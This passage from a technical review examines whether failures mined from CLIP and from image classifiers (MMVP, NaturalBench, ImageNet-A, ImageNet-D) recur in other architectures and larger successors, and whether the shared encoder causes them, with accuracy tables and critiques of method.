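If a model describes the sleeves correctly, its image encoder must have captured them. LLaVA-1.5 gave a correct description in 53% of the cases where it had answered the yes/no question wrong, and GPT-4o did so in 75%. In those cases, the error probably arose after the image was encoded.

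The correct answer to all 101 yes/no questions is "no", so a model that tends to agree with the questioner will fail without misreading anything. Zhao and colleagues left out the smaller version of LLaVA-1.5 because it tended to answer "yes" to everything. Asking for the description before the yes/no answer raised GPT-4V's accuracy from 28.7% to 52.5% and LLaVA-1.5's from 34.7% to 50.5%, but it also changes how readily a model agrees.

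### Captions that CLIP mismatches

*NaturalBench* is much larger, and it used CLIP-type models differently, to look for mistakes in matching images to captions. Given two photographs and their captions, a model computes four similarity scores, and it passes if both correct pairings score higher than both incorrect ones. From the Flickr30K collection, the builders selected about 2,000 pairs that both an OpenCLIP encoder and BLIP-2, an early multimodal model, had failed on. Annotators discarded about 800 of these because one caption suited both photographs.

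A language model then used the captions to write questions with opposite answers for the two photographs. The builders kept a question only if two annotators agreed on the answers. The builders repeated the process on a second collection, using a version of CLIP for long captions. The English part has 1,900 groups of two images and two questions. Each question is asked about both images, which gives 7,600 answers in total.

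Group accuracy is the share of groups in which all four answers are correct. Guessing would give 6.3%:

| System | Image encoder | Group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People | – | 92.1% |
| OpenAI o3 | undisclosed | 55.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | undisclosed | 47.3% |
| GPT-4o | undisclosed | 39.6% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | NaViT | 36.9% |
| Molmo-72B | CLIP | 29.3% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | SigLIP | 28.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | CLIP | 14.8% |

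This measure is strict. On single answers, o3 was right 86.1% of the time and people 97.5%.

Models with a CLIP encoder cover much of the range of scores. Molmo scored 14.7% with its smallest language model and 29.3% with its largest, using CLIP both times. Three models with the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 language model but different encoders scored similarly: 26.7% for Molmo with CLIP, 28.8% for LLaVA-OneVision with SigLIP and 29.1% for Qwen2-VL with NaViT. These models also differ in their training data, and SigLIP was trained similarly to CLIP, so the comparison is imperfect. But it gives no sign that replacing CLIP removes most of the failures.

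Much of the difficulty comes from models giving the same answer for both images. The builders measured this by moving the cut-off on each model's answer probabilities so that it had to answer differently for the two images. This is equivalent to asking for which image "yes" is more likely, so guessing would succeed half the time. With this adjustment, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on such pairs rose from 38.6% to 86.2%, and GPT-4o's from 65.0% to 94.0%. So LLaVA-1.5 usually had enough information from CLIP to tell the images apart, but didn't use it when answering about one image at a time. The corrected scores don't measure normal performance, since a user who asks about one picture doesn't supply a second for comparison.

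*NaturalBench* comes closest to including a control. It reports that pairing images by CLIP's mistakes produces hard questions more efficiently than methods such as random pairing. Random pairs are a weak control, though, because two unrelated photographs usually differ in many obvious ways. The comparison shows that mining finds similar images efficiently, but a tool that measured similarity without making CLIP's mistakes might do just as well.

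### How much of the gap remains

On *NaturalBench*, GPT-4o scored 52.5 points below humans, and o3, a leading model of 2025, scored 37.0 points below, about 70% of GPT-4o's gap. OpenAI and Google have since released much stronger models, so the gap may now be considerably smaller.

Small open models have improved more slowly. A leaderboard page from March 2026, Wizwand's *Compositional Reasoning on NaturalBench*, lists 34.1% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 30.4% for InternVL3.5-8B. The page labels these figures just "accuracy", but they are probably group accuracy, since guessing would get half of the single answers right. If so, the two models score 5 and 7 points higher than their 2024 versions.

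*Rethinking Latent Visual Reasoning* (Xiao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent MMVP scores, including 80.0% for the open model Qwen3-VL-235B. The paper doesn't define its measure, but several of its other scores correspond to whole numbers out of 300 questions and not out of 150 pairs, so the scores are probably percentages of single questions answered correctly. Comparing 80.0% with GPT-4V's pair accuracy of 38.7% would therefore overstate the progress. Qwen3-VL's pair accuracy would be between 60% and 80%. On single questions, it trails people by about 16 points, while GPT-4V trailed them by at least 26.

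Some of the remaining errors can be fixed without changing the encoder. Xiao and colleagues kept the image encoder of the smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B frozen and trained the model to retain visual evidence as it reasoned. It scored 72.0% on MMVP, compared with 64.2% when trained with an earlier method.

Higher scores on these benchmarks may also reflect training on the test questions or similar ones. MMVP's images came from public collections, and its questions have been public since 2024, so later models may have been trained on both. Similar questions can also help. Training GPT-4o on half of *NaturalBench* raised its group accuracy on the other half by about 10 points. To check for this, an evaluator could mine new CLIP-blind pairs from recent photographs, using the original thresholds, and compare a current model's accuracy on them with its accuracy on MMVP.

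## Do mined failures survive in other architectures and larger successors?

Mined failures often recur in models with a different architecture, at least among models of similar strength. Much stronger successors get most of those inputs right, but may still fail on harder inputs from the same category. The longest-running evidence comes from image classifiers.

### Photographs that fooled ResNet-50

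Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, gathered photographs of 200 kinds of animals and objects from sites such as Flickr and iNaturalist. They kept a photograph only if two versions of ResNet-50 both misclassified all ten crops of it and gave the correct answer no more than 15% confidence. Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 met these conditions. After limiting how often the same confusion could appear, the researchers picked 80 clear ones by hand. The full set, ImageNet-A, has 7,500 photographs, of which people recognise about 90%.

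These are the shares that later classifiers got right:

| Classifier | Correct on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1.8% |
| DenseNet-121 | 2.2% |
| ResNet-50, newly trained | 2.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 6.1% |
| Res2Net-152 | 22.4% |
| DeiT-base | 28.2% |
| DINOv3 | 86.9% |

DenseNet-121 has a different design from ResNet-50 but failed on 98% of the photographs. DeiT-base, a vision transformer, divides an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes words. It shares little with ResNet-50 except the ImageNet training images, but still failed on 72%.

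Ordinary classifiers get at least 90% of normal ImageNet photographs of the same 200 classes right, which suggests a lift of nearly 10 for DenseNet-121. But those photographs come from another source and are usually simpler, so this baseline is too easy. The unfiltered photographs from Flickr and iNaturalist would be a fairer baseline, but Hendrycks and colleagues don't report how other classifiers did on them.

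The last row of the table is from *DINOv3* (2025), which presents an image encoder with 7 billion parameters. Its developers froze the encoder and trained a simple classifier on top, using ImageNet. The transfer rate is only 13%, so ImageNet-A is now a poor guide to what such a model gets wrong. The classifier also misses 11.6% of ordinary ImageNet images, so the mined photographs are hardly harder for it than the standard test. This comparison slightly understates the difference in difficulty, because the standard test includes look-alike classes, such as Norfolk and Norwich terriers, that ImageNet-A leaves out. The mined photographs have also been public for years, and newer encoders may have seen some of them in training.

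### A fly on a flower

ImageNet-A consists of individual failures, with no descriptions that an evaluator could use to produce more. Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022) produced such descriptions in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*. They used the image generator Imagen to create many pictures of a class, such as flies, and collected those that a ResNet-50 misclassified. A captioning model described these failures, and Imagen generated new pictures from the captions. If the ResNet-50 misclassified the new pictures more often than ordinary pictures of flies, the caption described a real weakness.

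One such caption says that the fly is on a flower, which makes the classifier more likely to mistake it for a bee. Wiles and colleagues repeated this test on two vision transformers that are more accurate than ResNet-50:

| Classifier | Flies classified as bees | Flies on flowers classified as bees | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.0014% | 0.72% | 497 times |
| ViT-B/32 | 0.0002% | 0.023% | 114 times |
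| ViT-B/8 | 0.0002% | 0.0027% | 13.5 times |

The weakness recurs in both transformers, but ratios such as the 13.5-fold increase don't show how rare the mistake can be. ViT-B/8 makes it on about one picture in 37,000, compared with about one in 140 for ResNet-50, so someone using ViT-B/8 would hardly ever see it. The rates are probably higher on real photographs, because Imagen tends to draw typical flies. ResNet-50 fails on 8% of ImageNet's own photographs of flies, compared with 0.48% of the generated ones.

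The same study also measured how often individual failures transfer. Wiles and colleagues captioned the ImageNet-A photographs, generated new images from the captions, and kept 12,332 that a ResNet-50 misclassified and 9,536 that a vision transformer misclassified. An image counted as a failure for another classifier if the right label wasn't among that classifier's top three predictions.

A ResNet-50 retrained with the same data and settings but a different random seed failed on 78% of the original's failures, and a retrained transformer failed on 77% of its original's. So more than a fifth of the failures depended only on the random seed, and about 78% is a sensible baseline for transfer to other models. Models pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a collection of about 14 million images, failed on 39% to 53% of the ResNet-50's failures and 50% to 61% of the transformer's. The transformer was the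 more accurate of the two source models, so the higher failure rates on its examples fit the finding by Phang and colleagues that filtering with a stronger model leaves a harder test.

Some of this transfer may come from generated images that don't show the requested class. In a check of 2,000 generated images, 4% had this fault. The share is probably higher among mined failures, because classifiers seldom fail on correct images.

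The study also measured error consistency, or kappa, for 30 classifiers on the two sets combined. BiT-M and BiT-S are convolutional networks of the same design, but only BiT-M was trained on ImageNet-21K. The largest BiT-M had a kappa of 0.50 with a vision transformer also trained on ImageNet-21K, but only 0.36 with the BiT-S of the same size. In this case, sharing training images went with more similar errors than sharing an architecture did. BiT-S's lower accuracy could explain part of the gap, because unequal accuracies limit how high kappa can be.

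The two source models had a kappa of −0.15 with each other, largely because of how the images were selected. Each model fails on every image in its own set, while the other gets some of those images right. Without this selection, a negative kappa would normally suggest that the models find opposite things difficult.

### Does adding source models help?

If one classifier's failures are partly accidental, an obvious remedy is to keep only inputs that several models get wrong. Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2024) did this in *ImageNet-D*, using Stable Diffusion 2.1 pictures of everyday objects with unusual backgrounds, textures or materials, such as a bench in a swimming pool. They kept the pictures that all four source models (three versions of CLIP and a ResNet-50) misclassified, and paid workers to confirm that the object was recognisable. The final set has 4,835 pictures.

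Before this selection, one of the source models, CLIP's ViT-L/14, misclassified only 4% to 6% of the pictures. These are the failure rates of models that took no part in it:

| Target model | Ordinary ImageNet | ImageNet-D |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 | 31.3% | 90.7% |
| ResNet-101 | 32.3% | 87.4% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 32.1% | 78.1% |
| LLaVA | 20.7% | 50.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 14.2% | 35.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 10.9% | 28.1% |
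| MiniGPT-4 | 11.2% | 28.0% |

CLIP ViT-B/16 is closely related to three of the four sources, but it failed less often than ViT-L/16 and ResNet-101, which were trained only on ImageNet. A model's general weakness on unusual pictures may therefore matter more here than its similarity to the sources. We can't calculate the lift for these targets because Zhang and colleagues report results on the unselected pictures only for ViT-L/14.

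The last four models had the easier task of choosing between two labels, the correct one and the wrong one that CLIP found most likely. Guessing would give a failure rate of 50%, and LLaVA did no better. If MiniGPT-4 guessed whenever it didn't recognise an object, its 28% failure rate would mean that it failed to recognise more than half of the objects. LLaVA-NeXT failed more often than LLaVA-1.5, so a newer version doesn't always fail less.

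Using more source models raised the transfer rate. As Zhang and colleagues went from one source model to eight, the accuracy of three target models fell, although more slowly after the fourth. They seem to have run this experiment before the workers checked the pictures, and all eight source models would misclassify a picture of the wrong object. Some of the increase in transfer may therefore come from a growing share of faulty pictures.

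Difficulty alone would also produce this pattern. Take again the 200 hard inputs that any model fails with probability 0.6 and the 800 easy ones that it fails with probability 0.05. A new model with no connection to the others fails on:

- 46% of the 160 or so inputs that one source fails
- 59% of the 74 that two sources both fail
- 60% of the 26 that four sources all fail.

After two sources, nearly all the remaining inputs are hard, so further sources only shrink the set. An evaluator who wants prompts that an unknown model will probably fail should therefore use several sources, but can stop when the transfer rate levels off.

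### Ten encoders of the CLIP type

CLIP has had many successors that keep its basic method but use more data or a larger network. *Eyes Wide Shut?* gave ten encoders of this kind, including OpenAI's two, its test of matching images to descriptions. Random matching would get about 25% of the pairs right. The table gives the overall average and four of the nine visual patterns for seven of the encoders:

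| Encoder | Parameters (millions) | Average | State | Colour | Orientation | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ViT-L, 224 pixels | 428 | 19.3% | 20.0% | 53.3% | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| OpenAI ViT-L, 336 pixels | 428 | 20.0% | 40.0% | 20.0% | 0.0% | 6.7% |
| MetaCLIP ViT-L | 428 | 23.7% | 66.7% | 46.7% | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| SigLIP, 224 pixels | 877 | 37.8% | 53.3% | 66.7% | 26.7% | 20.0% |
| MetaCLIP ViT-H | 986 | 25.2% | 60.0% | 53.3% | 6.7% | 13.3% |
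| DFN ViT-H, 224 pixels | 986 | 39.3% | 73.3% | 66.7% | 20.0% | 13.3% |
| EVA02 | 5,045 | 33.3% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 13.3% | 20.0% |

According to the paper, larger networks and more data helped only with colour and with the state of an object, such as whether a butterfly's wings are open. The other seven patterns stayed hard for every encoder. But with 15 pairs per pattern, a single pair changes the score by 6.7 points, so the test can't reliably detect modest improvements. Viewpoint may be a third pattern that improved. OpenAI's encoders scored 13.3% and 33.3% on it, while SigLIP and the DFN encoder in the paper's table both scored 53.3%.

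Parameter count explains little of this. MetaCLIP's smaller encoder is the same size as OpenAI's but did much better on state. DFN and MetaCLIP ViT-H have the same parameter count and image resolution, but DFN matched about 53 of the 135 pairs and MetaCLIP 34. EVA02 is five times as large as either but falls between them. Higher resolution didn't help either, as DFN's average fell from 39.3% at 224 pixels to 34.8% at 378. The gains more likely come from differences in training data or method.

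The gap between OpenAI's encoders and the others also exaggerates progress, because the researchers mined most of the pairs using OpenAI's ViT-L. None of the ten encoders is newer than 2023, so the low scores on orientation and text may not hold for current encoders.

### A miner that adapts to its target

All these tests give different models the same inputs. *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL* (Jain, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a model to write new questions. This questioner is given a photograph and generates a question about it, the target model answers, and a third model checks whether the question was valid and the answer wrong. Reinforcement learning rewards the questioner for valid questions that the target gets wrong, with a larger reward if they differ from earlier ones.

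The researchers used 1,000 everyday photographs and three target models. Qwen2.5-VL-3B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B are two sizes of the same generation, and Qwen3-VL-8B is from the next. The table gives the share of valid questions that each target got wrong. Expert iteration is a simpler training method that repeatedly fine-tunes the questioner on its own successful questions.

| Questioner and training method | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
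|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, reinforcement learning | 47.6% | 44.6% | 29.4% |
| 7B, reinforcement learning | 51.3% | 54.3% | 39.0% |
| 3B, expert iteration | 38.4% | 28.7% | 23.7% |
| 7B, expert iteration | 40.7% | 31.5% | 26.8% |

The targets almost certainly received different questions, so the fall from 47.6% to 29.4% is not a transfer rate. The method trains a questioner against one target, and the share of valid questions varied between targets, from 81.9% to 85.1% for the 3B questioner. A fixed set of questions should have given the same share each time, because a question's validity doesn't depend on the target's answer. The study therefore shows how far categories of failure recur when someone mines each model separately.

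Jain and colleagues write that failures fall consistently as the target grows, but in the second row the 7B model failed more often than the 3B model. With reinforcement learning, the clear improvement comes between the 7B and 8B models, which are nearly the same size but a generation apart. Expert iteration found far fewer failures in the 7B model than in the 3B. Probably the 7B model was better at most questions, and the questioner trained by reinforcement learning compensated by finding ones it still got wrong.

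The researchers also sorted the questions by the skills needed to answer them. These are the failure rates for some of the skills:

| Skill | 3B target, 3B questioner | 8B target, 3B questioner | 8B target, 7B questioner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising signs | 57.5% | 49.9% | 60.6% |
| Recognising logos | 56.6% | 49.3% | 55.1% |
| Recognising user interfaces | 56.6% | 23.5% | 50.0% |
| Judging what is next to what | 51.4% | 16.4% | 16.3% |
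| Detecting fine differences | 58.2% | 12.2% | not listed |

Signs and logos were difficult for every target, with either questioner. Questions about which objects are next to each other became much easier for the 8B model, and the stronger questioner didn't make them harder. Questions about user interfaces also seemed to become easier, but the stronger questioner raised their failure rate from 23.5% to 50.0%.

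These rows come from lists of the ten most persistent and ten most variable skills, out of roughly a hundred or more. Extreme results in such lists are partly luck, especially for skills with few questions, which probably include reading user interfaces because everyday photographs don't show many of them. The judging is also uncertain, because Gemini 3 Flash decided which answers were wrong and agreed with people on 75% of them. If it also misreads small signs, some of the persistent failures may be judging errors.

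Testing the other two models, without retraining, on the questions the 3B model failed would show how many individual failures transfer. Jain and colleagues already have the questions and the models, so this would add little work to their study.

### Small and large language models

In *CRITICL*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) compared the kinds of mistakes that small and large language models make on mathematics problems. GPT-4o-mini labelled each wrong solution with descriptions such as "arithmetic sign error" or "problem misinterpretation". They then ranked the labels by frequency for each model and correlated the rankings.

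The pooled mistakes of three small Qwen models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, had a rank correlation of 0.91 with those of the 72-billion-parameter model. The corresponding correlation for the Llama family was 0.88. The best single small model reached 0.84 for Qwen and 0.81 for Llama, so pooling helped. Correlations between families were only 0.43 and 0.46.

If the rankings cover the 20 labels in the study's standard list, a correlation must exceed about 0.45 to be statistically significant, so the evidence of similarity between families is weak. The two families also shared only four of their ten most common labels, while two random rankings of 20 labels would share five of their top ten on average. GPT-4o-mini's labelling habits can't easily explain the high correlations within families, because the same model labelled both families.

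As with accuracy across categories, a similar ranking doesn't mean that the same problems fail. On the MATH benchmark, with no examples in the prompt, Qwen's 32-billion-parameter model got 57.9% of problems wrong and the 72-billion one 36.8%. Even if the smaller model also failed every problem the larger one did, only about 64% of its failures would have recurred in the larger model. The larger model might make fewer mistakes of every kind in about the same proportions, which would leave the ranking unchanged.

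Wu and colleagues also tested whether small models' mistakes can help a large one. They put critiques of small models' wrong solutions into the large Qwen model's prompt and measured its accuracy on MATH. Accuracy was 84.0% with critiques of Qwen's mistakes, 82.3% with critiques of Llama's mistakes, and 81.1% with retrieved examples of correct solutions. Both kinds of critique therefore helped more than correct examples, and critiques of mistakes from the same model family helped most. The researchers suggest that models in a family inherit common tendencies from their design and training, but note that they haven't shown this to be the cause.

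### Which failures fade?

Failures seem to become less common when a successor's training covers the situations that caused them. Pretraining a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-21K raised its accuracy on ImageNet-A from 2.2% to 11.4% without changing its architecture. Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 further on generated pictures that their source models had classified correctly, and its accuracy on ImageNet-D rose from 8.6% to 27.9%. The kind of data seems to have mattered, because extra ImageNet photographs raised accuracy only to 10.4%.

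Training on the failures themselves can work even better, but only if later inputs resemble them. After Wiles and colleagues retrained their vision transformer with some of its generated failures added to the training data, its accuracy on the held-out failures rose from 5.6% to 88.1%. Some of the held-out images may have been generated from the same captions as the training images, however. When Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on four fifths of ImageNet-A, it still classified less than 2% of the remainder correctly. The training set had only about 30 photographs per class, and each may have been difficult for a different reason.

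A narrow failure, such as mistaking a fly on a flower for a bee, can disappear almost completely because there are only so many ways to photograph it. Signs can always be made harder to recognise by making them smaller, further away or half hidden, so a good enough miner will probably find one that a stronger model can't read. This would explain why models keep failing in broad categories long after they handle the inputs that first revealed them. It also makes "still fails on signs" a weak prediction unless the evaluator states how hard the signs are.

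An evaluator therefore needs both the old inputs and a new search to find out whether a successor has fixed a failure. Retesting only the old inputs would make ImageNet-A look nearly solved without revealing what DINOv3 still gets wrong. Without those inputs, a new search can't show whether the earlier failures went away. The search's result also depends on the miner. With only the 3B questioner, Jain and colleagues would have listed user interfaces among the weaknesses that the newer model had largely overcome.

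## Is the shared component the cause of the shared failure?

A shared encoder causes some of the failures that CLIP has in common with larger systems, but not as many as the similarity scores suggest. LLaVA-1.5 uses CLIP's image encoder and can almost always tell left from right, which CLIP itself almost never can. In Stable Diffusion, text encoders trained on negation removed about a fifth of the failures on prompts that rule something out, according to their developers, but made no measurable difference on NegT2IBench.

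### What the bottleneck argument proves

Suppose a system turns each input x into an embedding E(x), and the rest of the system, G, receives only that embedding and some random noise z. If two inputs have the same embedding, E(x) = E(y), then

G(E(x), z) = G(E(y), z)

for every z, so the system produces each possible output equally often for both inputs. If no output is right for both, every output is wrong for at least one of them, and

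P(wrong on x) + P(wrong on y) ≥ 1.

A system that gets x right 90% of the time must therefore get y wrong at least 90% of the time. A larger denoiser or a better language model can't change this while the encoder stays the same.

The proof requires identical embeddings, and mined pairs are only close. Take two embeddings u and v of length 1 with a cosine similarity of s, and let w be the direction from v to u, also scaled to length 1. Then

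u · w = √((1 − s)/2) and v · w = −√((1 − s)/2).

At a similarity of 0.99, these values are +0.07 and −0.07. At MultiMon's threshold of 0.88, they are +0.24 and −0.24. A single unit in the next layer could compute this product, and later layers could amplify the difference as much as necessary, so high similarity doesn't prevent a later network from telling two inputs apart. Learning to do so is harder, because the network has to find a direction that separates "few" from "many" in thousands of different captions, and its training has to reward using that direction.

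The proof also requires that G receives no other information about the input. MultiMon and *Eyes Wide Shut?* both compared summary vectors, one for each caption or image. If the larger system uses a different output of the same encoder, it may still distinguish two inputs with identical summary vectors.

### Left and right

Li and colleagues tested this with What'sUp, a set of 820 photographs of household objects in different arrangements. In one pair, a mug is to the left of a plate in the first photograph and to the right of it in the second. The model has to choose the right caption for each photograph and gets credit only if both choices are correct, so guessing would give 25%. Every pair of objects appears in every arrangement, so a model can't succeed just by learning that cups are usually on tables.

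CLIP chooses the caption whose embedding is closer to that of the image. For LLaVA-1.5, the researchers compared how likely the model was to answer "yes" when asked whether the picture showed each caption. These are the shares of pairs that each model got right:

| Arrangement | CLIP | LLaVA-1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Left or right, first set | 1.9% | 93.2% |
| Left or right, second set | 10.8% | 97.1% |
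| On or under | 23.3% | 52.4% |
| In front or behind | 7.8% | 52.9% |

CLIP and LLaVA-1.5 use the same frozen image encoder. In the first set, CLIP got 49.0% of the individual photographs right but only 1.9% of the pairs, so it chose the same caption for both photographs in about 94% of pairs. LLaVA-1.5 did not share this failure, although anyone who had mined it from CLIP would have predicted that it would.

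Two other language models with the same frozen encoder, Phi-3-V and LLaMA-3-V, scored 95.1% and 96.1% on the first set. The scoring method doesn't explain the result either, since LLaVA-1.5 got 98.1% of these pairs right when it answered an ordinary question. The wording of the question did matter. LLaMA-3-V's score fell to 80.6% with ordinary questions, even in the wording that suited it best.

### One summary or 576 patches

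CLIP's summary of an image comes from the class token, an extra token that the encoder processes alongside the patches. The tokens exchange information at every layer, so by the last layer the class token can represent the whole image. LLaVA-1.5 uses only the patch vectors.

To see how much this matters, Li and colleagues trained a version of LLaVA-1.5 that received only the summary token. They compared it with their own reproduction of the normal model, which they had trained by the same inexpensive method:

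| Arrangement | All patch vectors | Summary token only |
|---|---|---|
| Left or right, first set | 68.9% | 8.7% |
| Left or right, second set | 78.4% | 4.9% |
| On or under | 52.4% | 8.7% |
| In front or behind | 72.5% | 12.7% |

With only the summary token, LLaVA-1.5 failed much as CLIP does. The simplest explanation is that the patch vectors encode how the objects are arranged and the summary token mostly doesn't. But the language model also had to work with one vector instead of 576, which may have made everything harder to learn. The first explanation would be better supported if the restricted model could still name the objects in the photographs as well as the normal one.

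Differences in training data don't seem to explain the gap. The researchers converted LLaVA-1.5's training data into captions and trained CLIP further on them. About 13,500 of the original examples mentioned left or right, but CLIP's score on the first set stayed at 1.9%. It fell to 1.0% when they added false captions with the directions swapped. Two similar models, SigLIP and EVA-CLIP, did no better. The researchers lacked the computing power to train CLIP from scratch or in larger batches, so they can't rule out that much more training would help.

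CLIP's score rose to 9.7% when it used the patch vectors and to 22.3% when it also received their positions, which is still below guessing. Giving this last version a stronger text encoder, made from a Llama 3 language model, lowered its score to 10.7%.

The researchers then converted LLaVA-1.5 into a model that works like CLIP, summarizing an image in a single vector and comparing it with caption vectors. It got 95.1% of the left/right pairs right when it received the question along with the image, and none when it received only an instruction to represent the image. So one vector can record which object is on the left if the model has the question when it computes the vector. CLIP computes its vector before any question or caption is available, and one general-purpose vector can't include every detail. Mining summary vectors will therefore find many details that the encoder registered but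 left out of the summary.

### Why LLaVA-1.5 has two scores on MMVP

Li and colleagues report a pair accuracy of 36.0% for LLaVA-1.5 on MMVP, the benchmark of image pairs that CLIP confuses, while *Eyes Wide Shut?* reports 24.7%. Most of the difference seems to come from the scoring, because the model scored 25.3% when Li and colleagues let it answer the questions normally.

The higher figure comes from rewriting the questions as captions and checking which of the two images made "yes" more likely for each caption. Like the adjusted scores on NaturalBench, this removes the effect of a model's tendency to give the same answer for both images.

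By this measure, the systems with the same frozen encoder differ widely on MMVP:

| System | Pair accuracy |
|---|---|
| CLIP | 14.0% |
| Phi-3-V | 30.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 36.0% |
| LLaMA-3-V | 50.0% |

LLaVA-1.5 and LLaMA-3-V use the same encoder, so the encoder can't be responsible for LLaVA-1.5 scoring 14 points lower. The encoder may not supply enough information for some of the pairs that even LLaMA-3-V misses.

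How a model chooses its words also affects its score. Li and colleagues used a method that compares LLaVA-1.5's predictions with and without the image and emphasizes whatever the image changed. The model's score for ordinary answers rose from 25.3% to 31.3% without any change to its weights. The researchers take this as a sign that LLaVA-1.5 relies too little on the image.

Larger systems can also fail where CLIP succeeds. On COCO-Counterfactuals, another test of matching captions to images, CLIP got 87.7% of pairs right and LLaVA-1.5 got 57.9%. However, the test was built using CLIP embeddings, which may have favoured CLIP.

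### Adding an encoder that sees the difference

If CLIP's image encoder causes the failures on MMVP, a different encoder should fix many of them. *Eyes Wide Shut?* tested this with DINOv2, the encoder that its researchers had used to confirm that the images in each pair look different. They retrained LLaVA on weighted sums of the two encoders' vectors, and also measured how well it followed instructions:

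| Share of DINOv2 | MMVP pair accuracy | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.5% | 81.8 |
| 50% | 12.0% | 78.6 |
| 75% | 18.7% | 75.8 |
| 100% | 13.4% | 68.5 |

Adding DINOv2 helped, so CLIP's encoder probably contributes to the failures. But even without CLIP, LLaVA failed on 87% of the pairs, even though the researchers had chosen those pairs because DINOv2 separates them. The rest of the system evidently couldn't use the difference. One likely reason is that DINOv2 learned without text, so its vectors are harder to translate into a form a language model can use. The drop in instruction following fits this explanation.

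The researchers also tried interleaving the two sets of vectors instead of adding them. LLaVA's score rose from 5.5% to 16.7%, with no loss in instruction following. The stronger LLaVA-1.5's score rose from 24.7% to 28.0% (37 pairs to 42), which could easily be chance. Li and colleagues quote 31.3% for the same experiment, which would be 47 pairs.

Moving from LLaVA to LLaVA-1.5 made a larger difference, raising the score from 6.0% to 24.7%. Both models used CLIP's encoder at the same resolution, so the improvement came from changes outside the encoder, though it only brought the model up to the level of guessing.

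### Do the middle layers hold the right answer?

Zhang (2026), in *Encoded but Disconnected*, examined what happens inside the language model after it receives the image. Zhang took the model's internal state at a middle layer and applied the step that normally turns the last layer's state into a word. Zhang counted the right answer as encoded if it ranked first at any layer within a chosen range. The questions came from POPE, a test that asks whether a particular object is in a photograph.

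By this count, the middle layers held the right answer in 74.5% of LLaVA-1.5's errors, 91.0% of Qwen2.5-VL's and 68.5% of InternVL3's. If the count is correct, the image encoder had usually supplied the necessary information, and the language model lost it later.

The detailed results for LLaVA-1.5 suggest a simpler explanation, that its middle layers favour "yes" regardless of the image. Of its 200 errors, 148 were wrong "no" answers and 52 were wrong "yes" answers. The middle layers ranked "yes" first at some point in all 148 wrong "no" answers, but ranked "no" first in only about one of the 52 wrong "yes" answers. One could check this explanation using photographs for which LLaVA-1.5 correctly answers "no". If the middle layers rank "yes" first there too, that ranking doesn't show that the model had found the object.

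Zhang also tested whether the middle layers influence the final answer, by copying their state from a question the model had answered correctly into one it had answered wrongly. This corrected none of 50 errors for LLaVA-1.5, none of 44 for Qwen2.5-VL and at most one of 50 for InternVL3, whichever layer Zhang copied. Zhang concludes that the encoded answer doesn't drive the output.

But the design makes that result hard to interpret. Zhang used only pairs of questions with opposite right answers, so if the model had wrongly said "no", the copied state came from a question to which it had correctly said "no". Copying that state would probably leave the error in place even if the layer completely determined the answer.

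POPE's photographs were also not selected for confusing CLIP. On MMVP, the middle layers held the right answer in only 29.5% of LLaVA-1.5's errors, so the encoder could be responsible for a larger share of them. This figure needs checking, because Zhang describes the questions as having five options, but MMVP's have two.

LazyBench provides better evidence that the information can get through, since LLaVA-1.5 often described correctly the details that it got wrong in yes/no questions.

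### What image generators read

Generators differ in which outputs of CLIP's text encoder they use:

| System | Input from the text |
|---|---|
| Shap-E | the summary vector only |
| DALL-E 2 | the summary vector and an encoding of the full caption |
| SDXL | one vector per token and a summary vector |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | one vector per token |

The bottleneck argument applies most directly to Shap-E, which takes only the vector that MultiMon compared as input. In DALL-E 2's published design, a prior like VideoFusion's predicts a CLIP image embedding from both that vector and the full caption, and a decoder generates the picture from that embedding. The full caption can supply a detail that the vector lacks, but the detail can still be lost if the image embedding doesn't represent it.

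For Stable Diffusion 1.5, the strict argument almost never applies, because the token vectors differ from the first changed word onwards. Even swapping two nouns changes the vectors. The encoder computes the vector for "lion" before it reaches "hunting" in "a lion hunting a gazelle", but after it in "a gazelle hunting a lion". The denoiser receives different vectors for the two captions, but it still has to learn how that difference should affect the picture.

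Researchers disagree about how much CLIP's text encoder loses. Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023) studied how much of a caption one can recover from its CLIP embedding. Li and colleagues cite that study and the MultiMon paper for the view that the encoder discards details such as word order, negation, position and number. Li and colleagues also cite Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), who argue that CLIP's embeddings do preserve how words combine, and that the problem lies in matching text with images. If so, a generator that works directly from the text vectors could use information that CLIP's matching doesn't use. Evaluators could investigate this by measuring the similarity of MultiMon's pairs token by token, using the vectors Stable Diffusion receives.

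### Replacing the text encoder

Swapping only a generator's encoder is a more direct test. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) did this in *Know "No" Better* with NegationCLIP, a version of CLIP whose text encoder they had trained further on 229,000 image–caption pairs that include negation. They kept the image encoder frozen so that the new text vectors would stay compatible with systems built for the old ones.

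They put the new encoder into two generators, without retraining either, and tested 107 prompts such as "a street with no lights". Each prompt produced five images, and an image counted as correct if it showed the subject and left out whatever the prompt had excluded. Cai, Thomason and Rostami (2025), in *TNG-CLIP*, ran a similar test with their own negation-trained encoder and 2,000 prompts:

| Generator | New encoder | Before | After |
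|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | NegationCLIP | 29.5% | 44.9% |
| SDXL | NegationCLIP | 30.8% | 42.1% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | TNG-CLIP | 32.6% | 45.7% |

Replacing only the encoder removed between 16% and 22% of the failures, depending on the new encoder, so the original encoder must have caused some of them. More than half of the images were still wrong.

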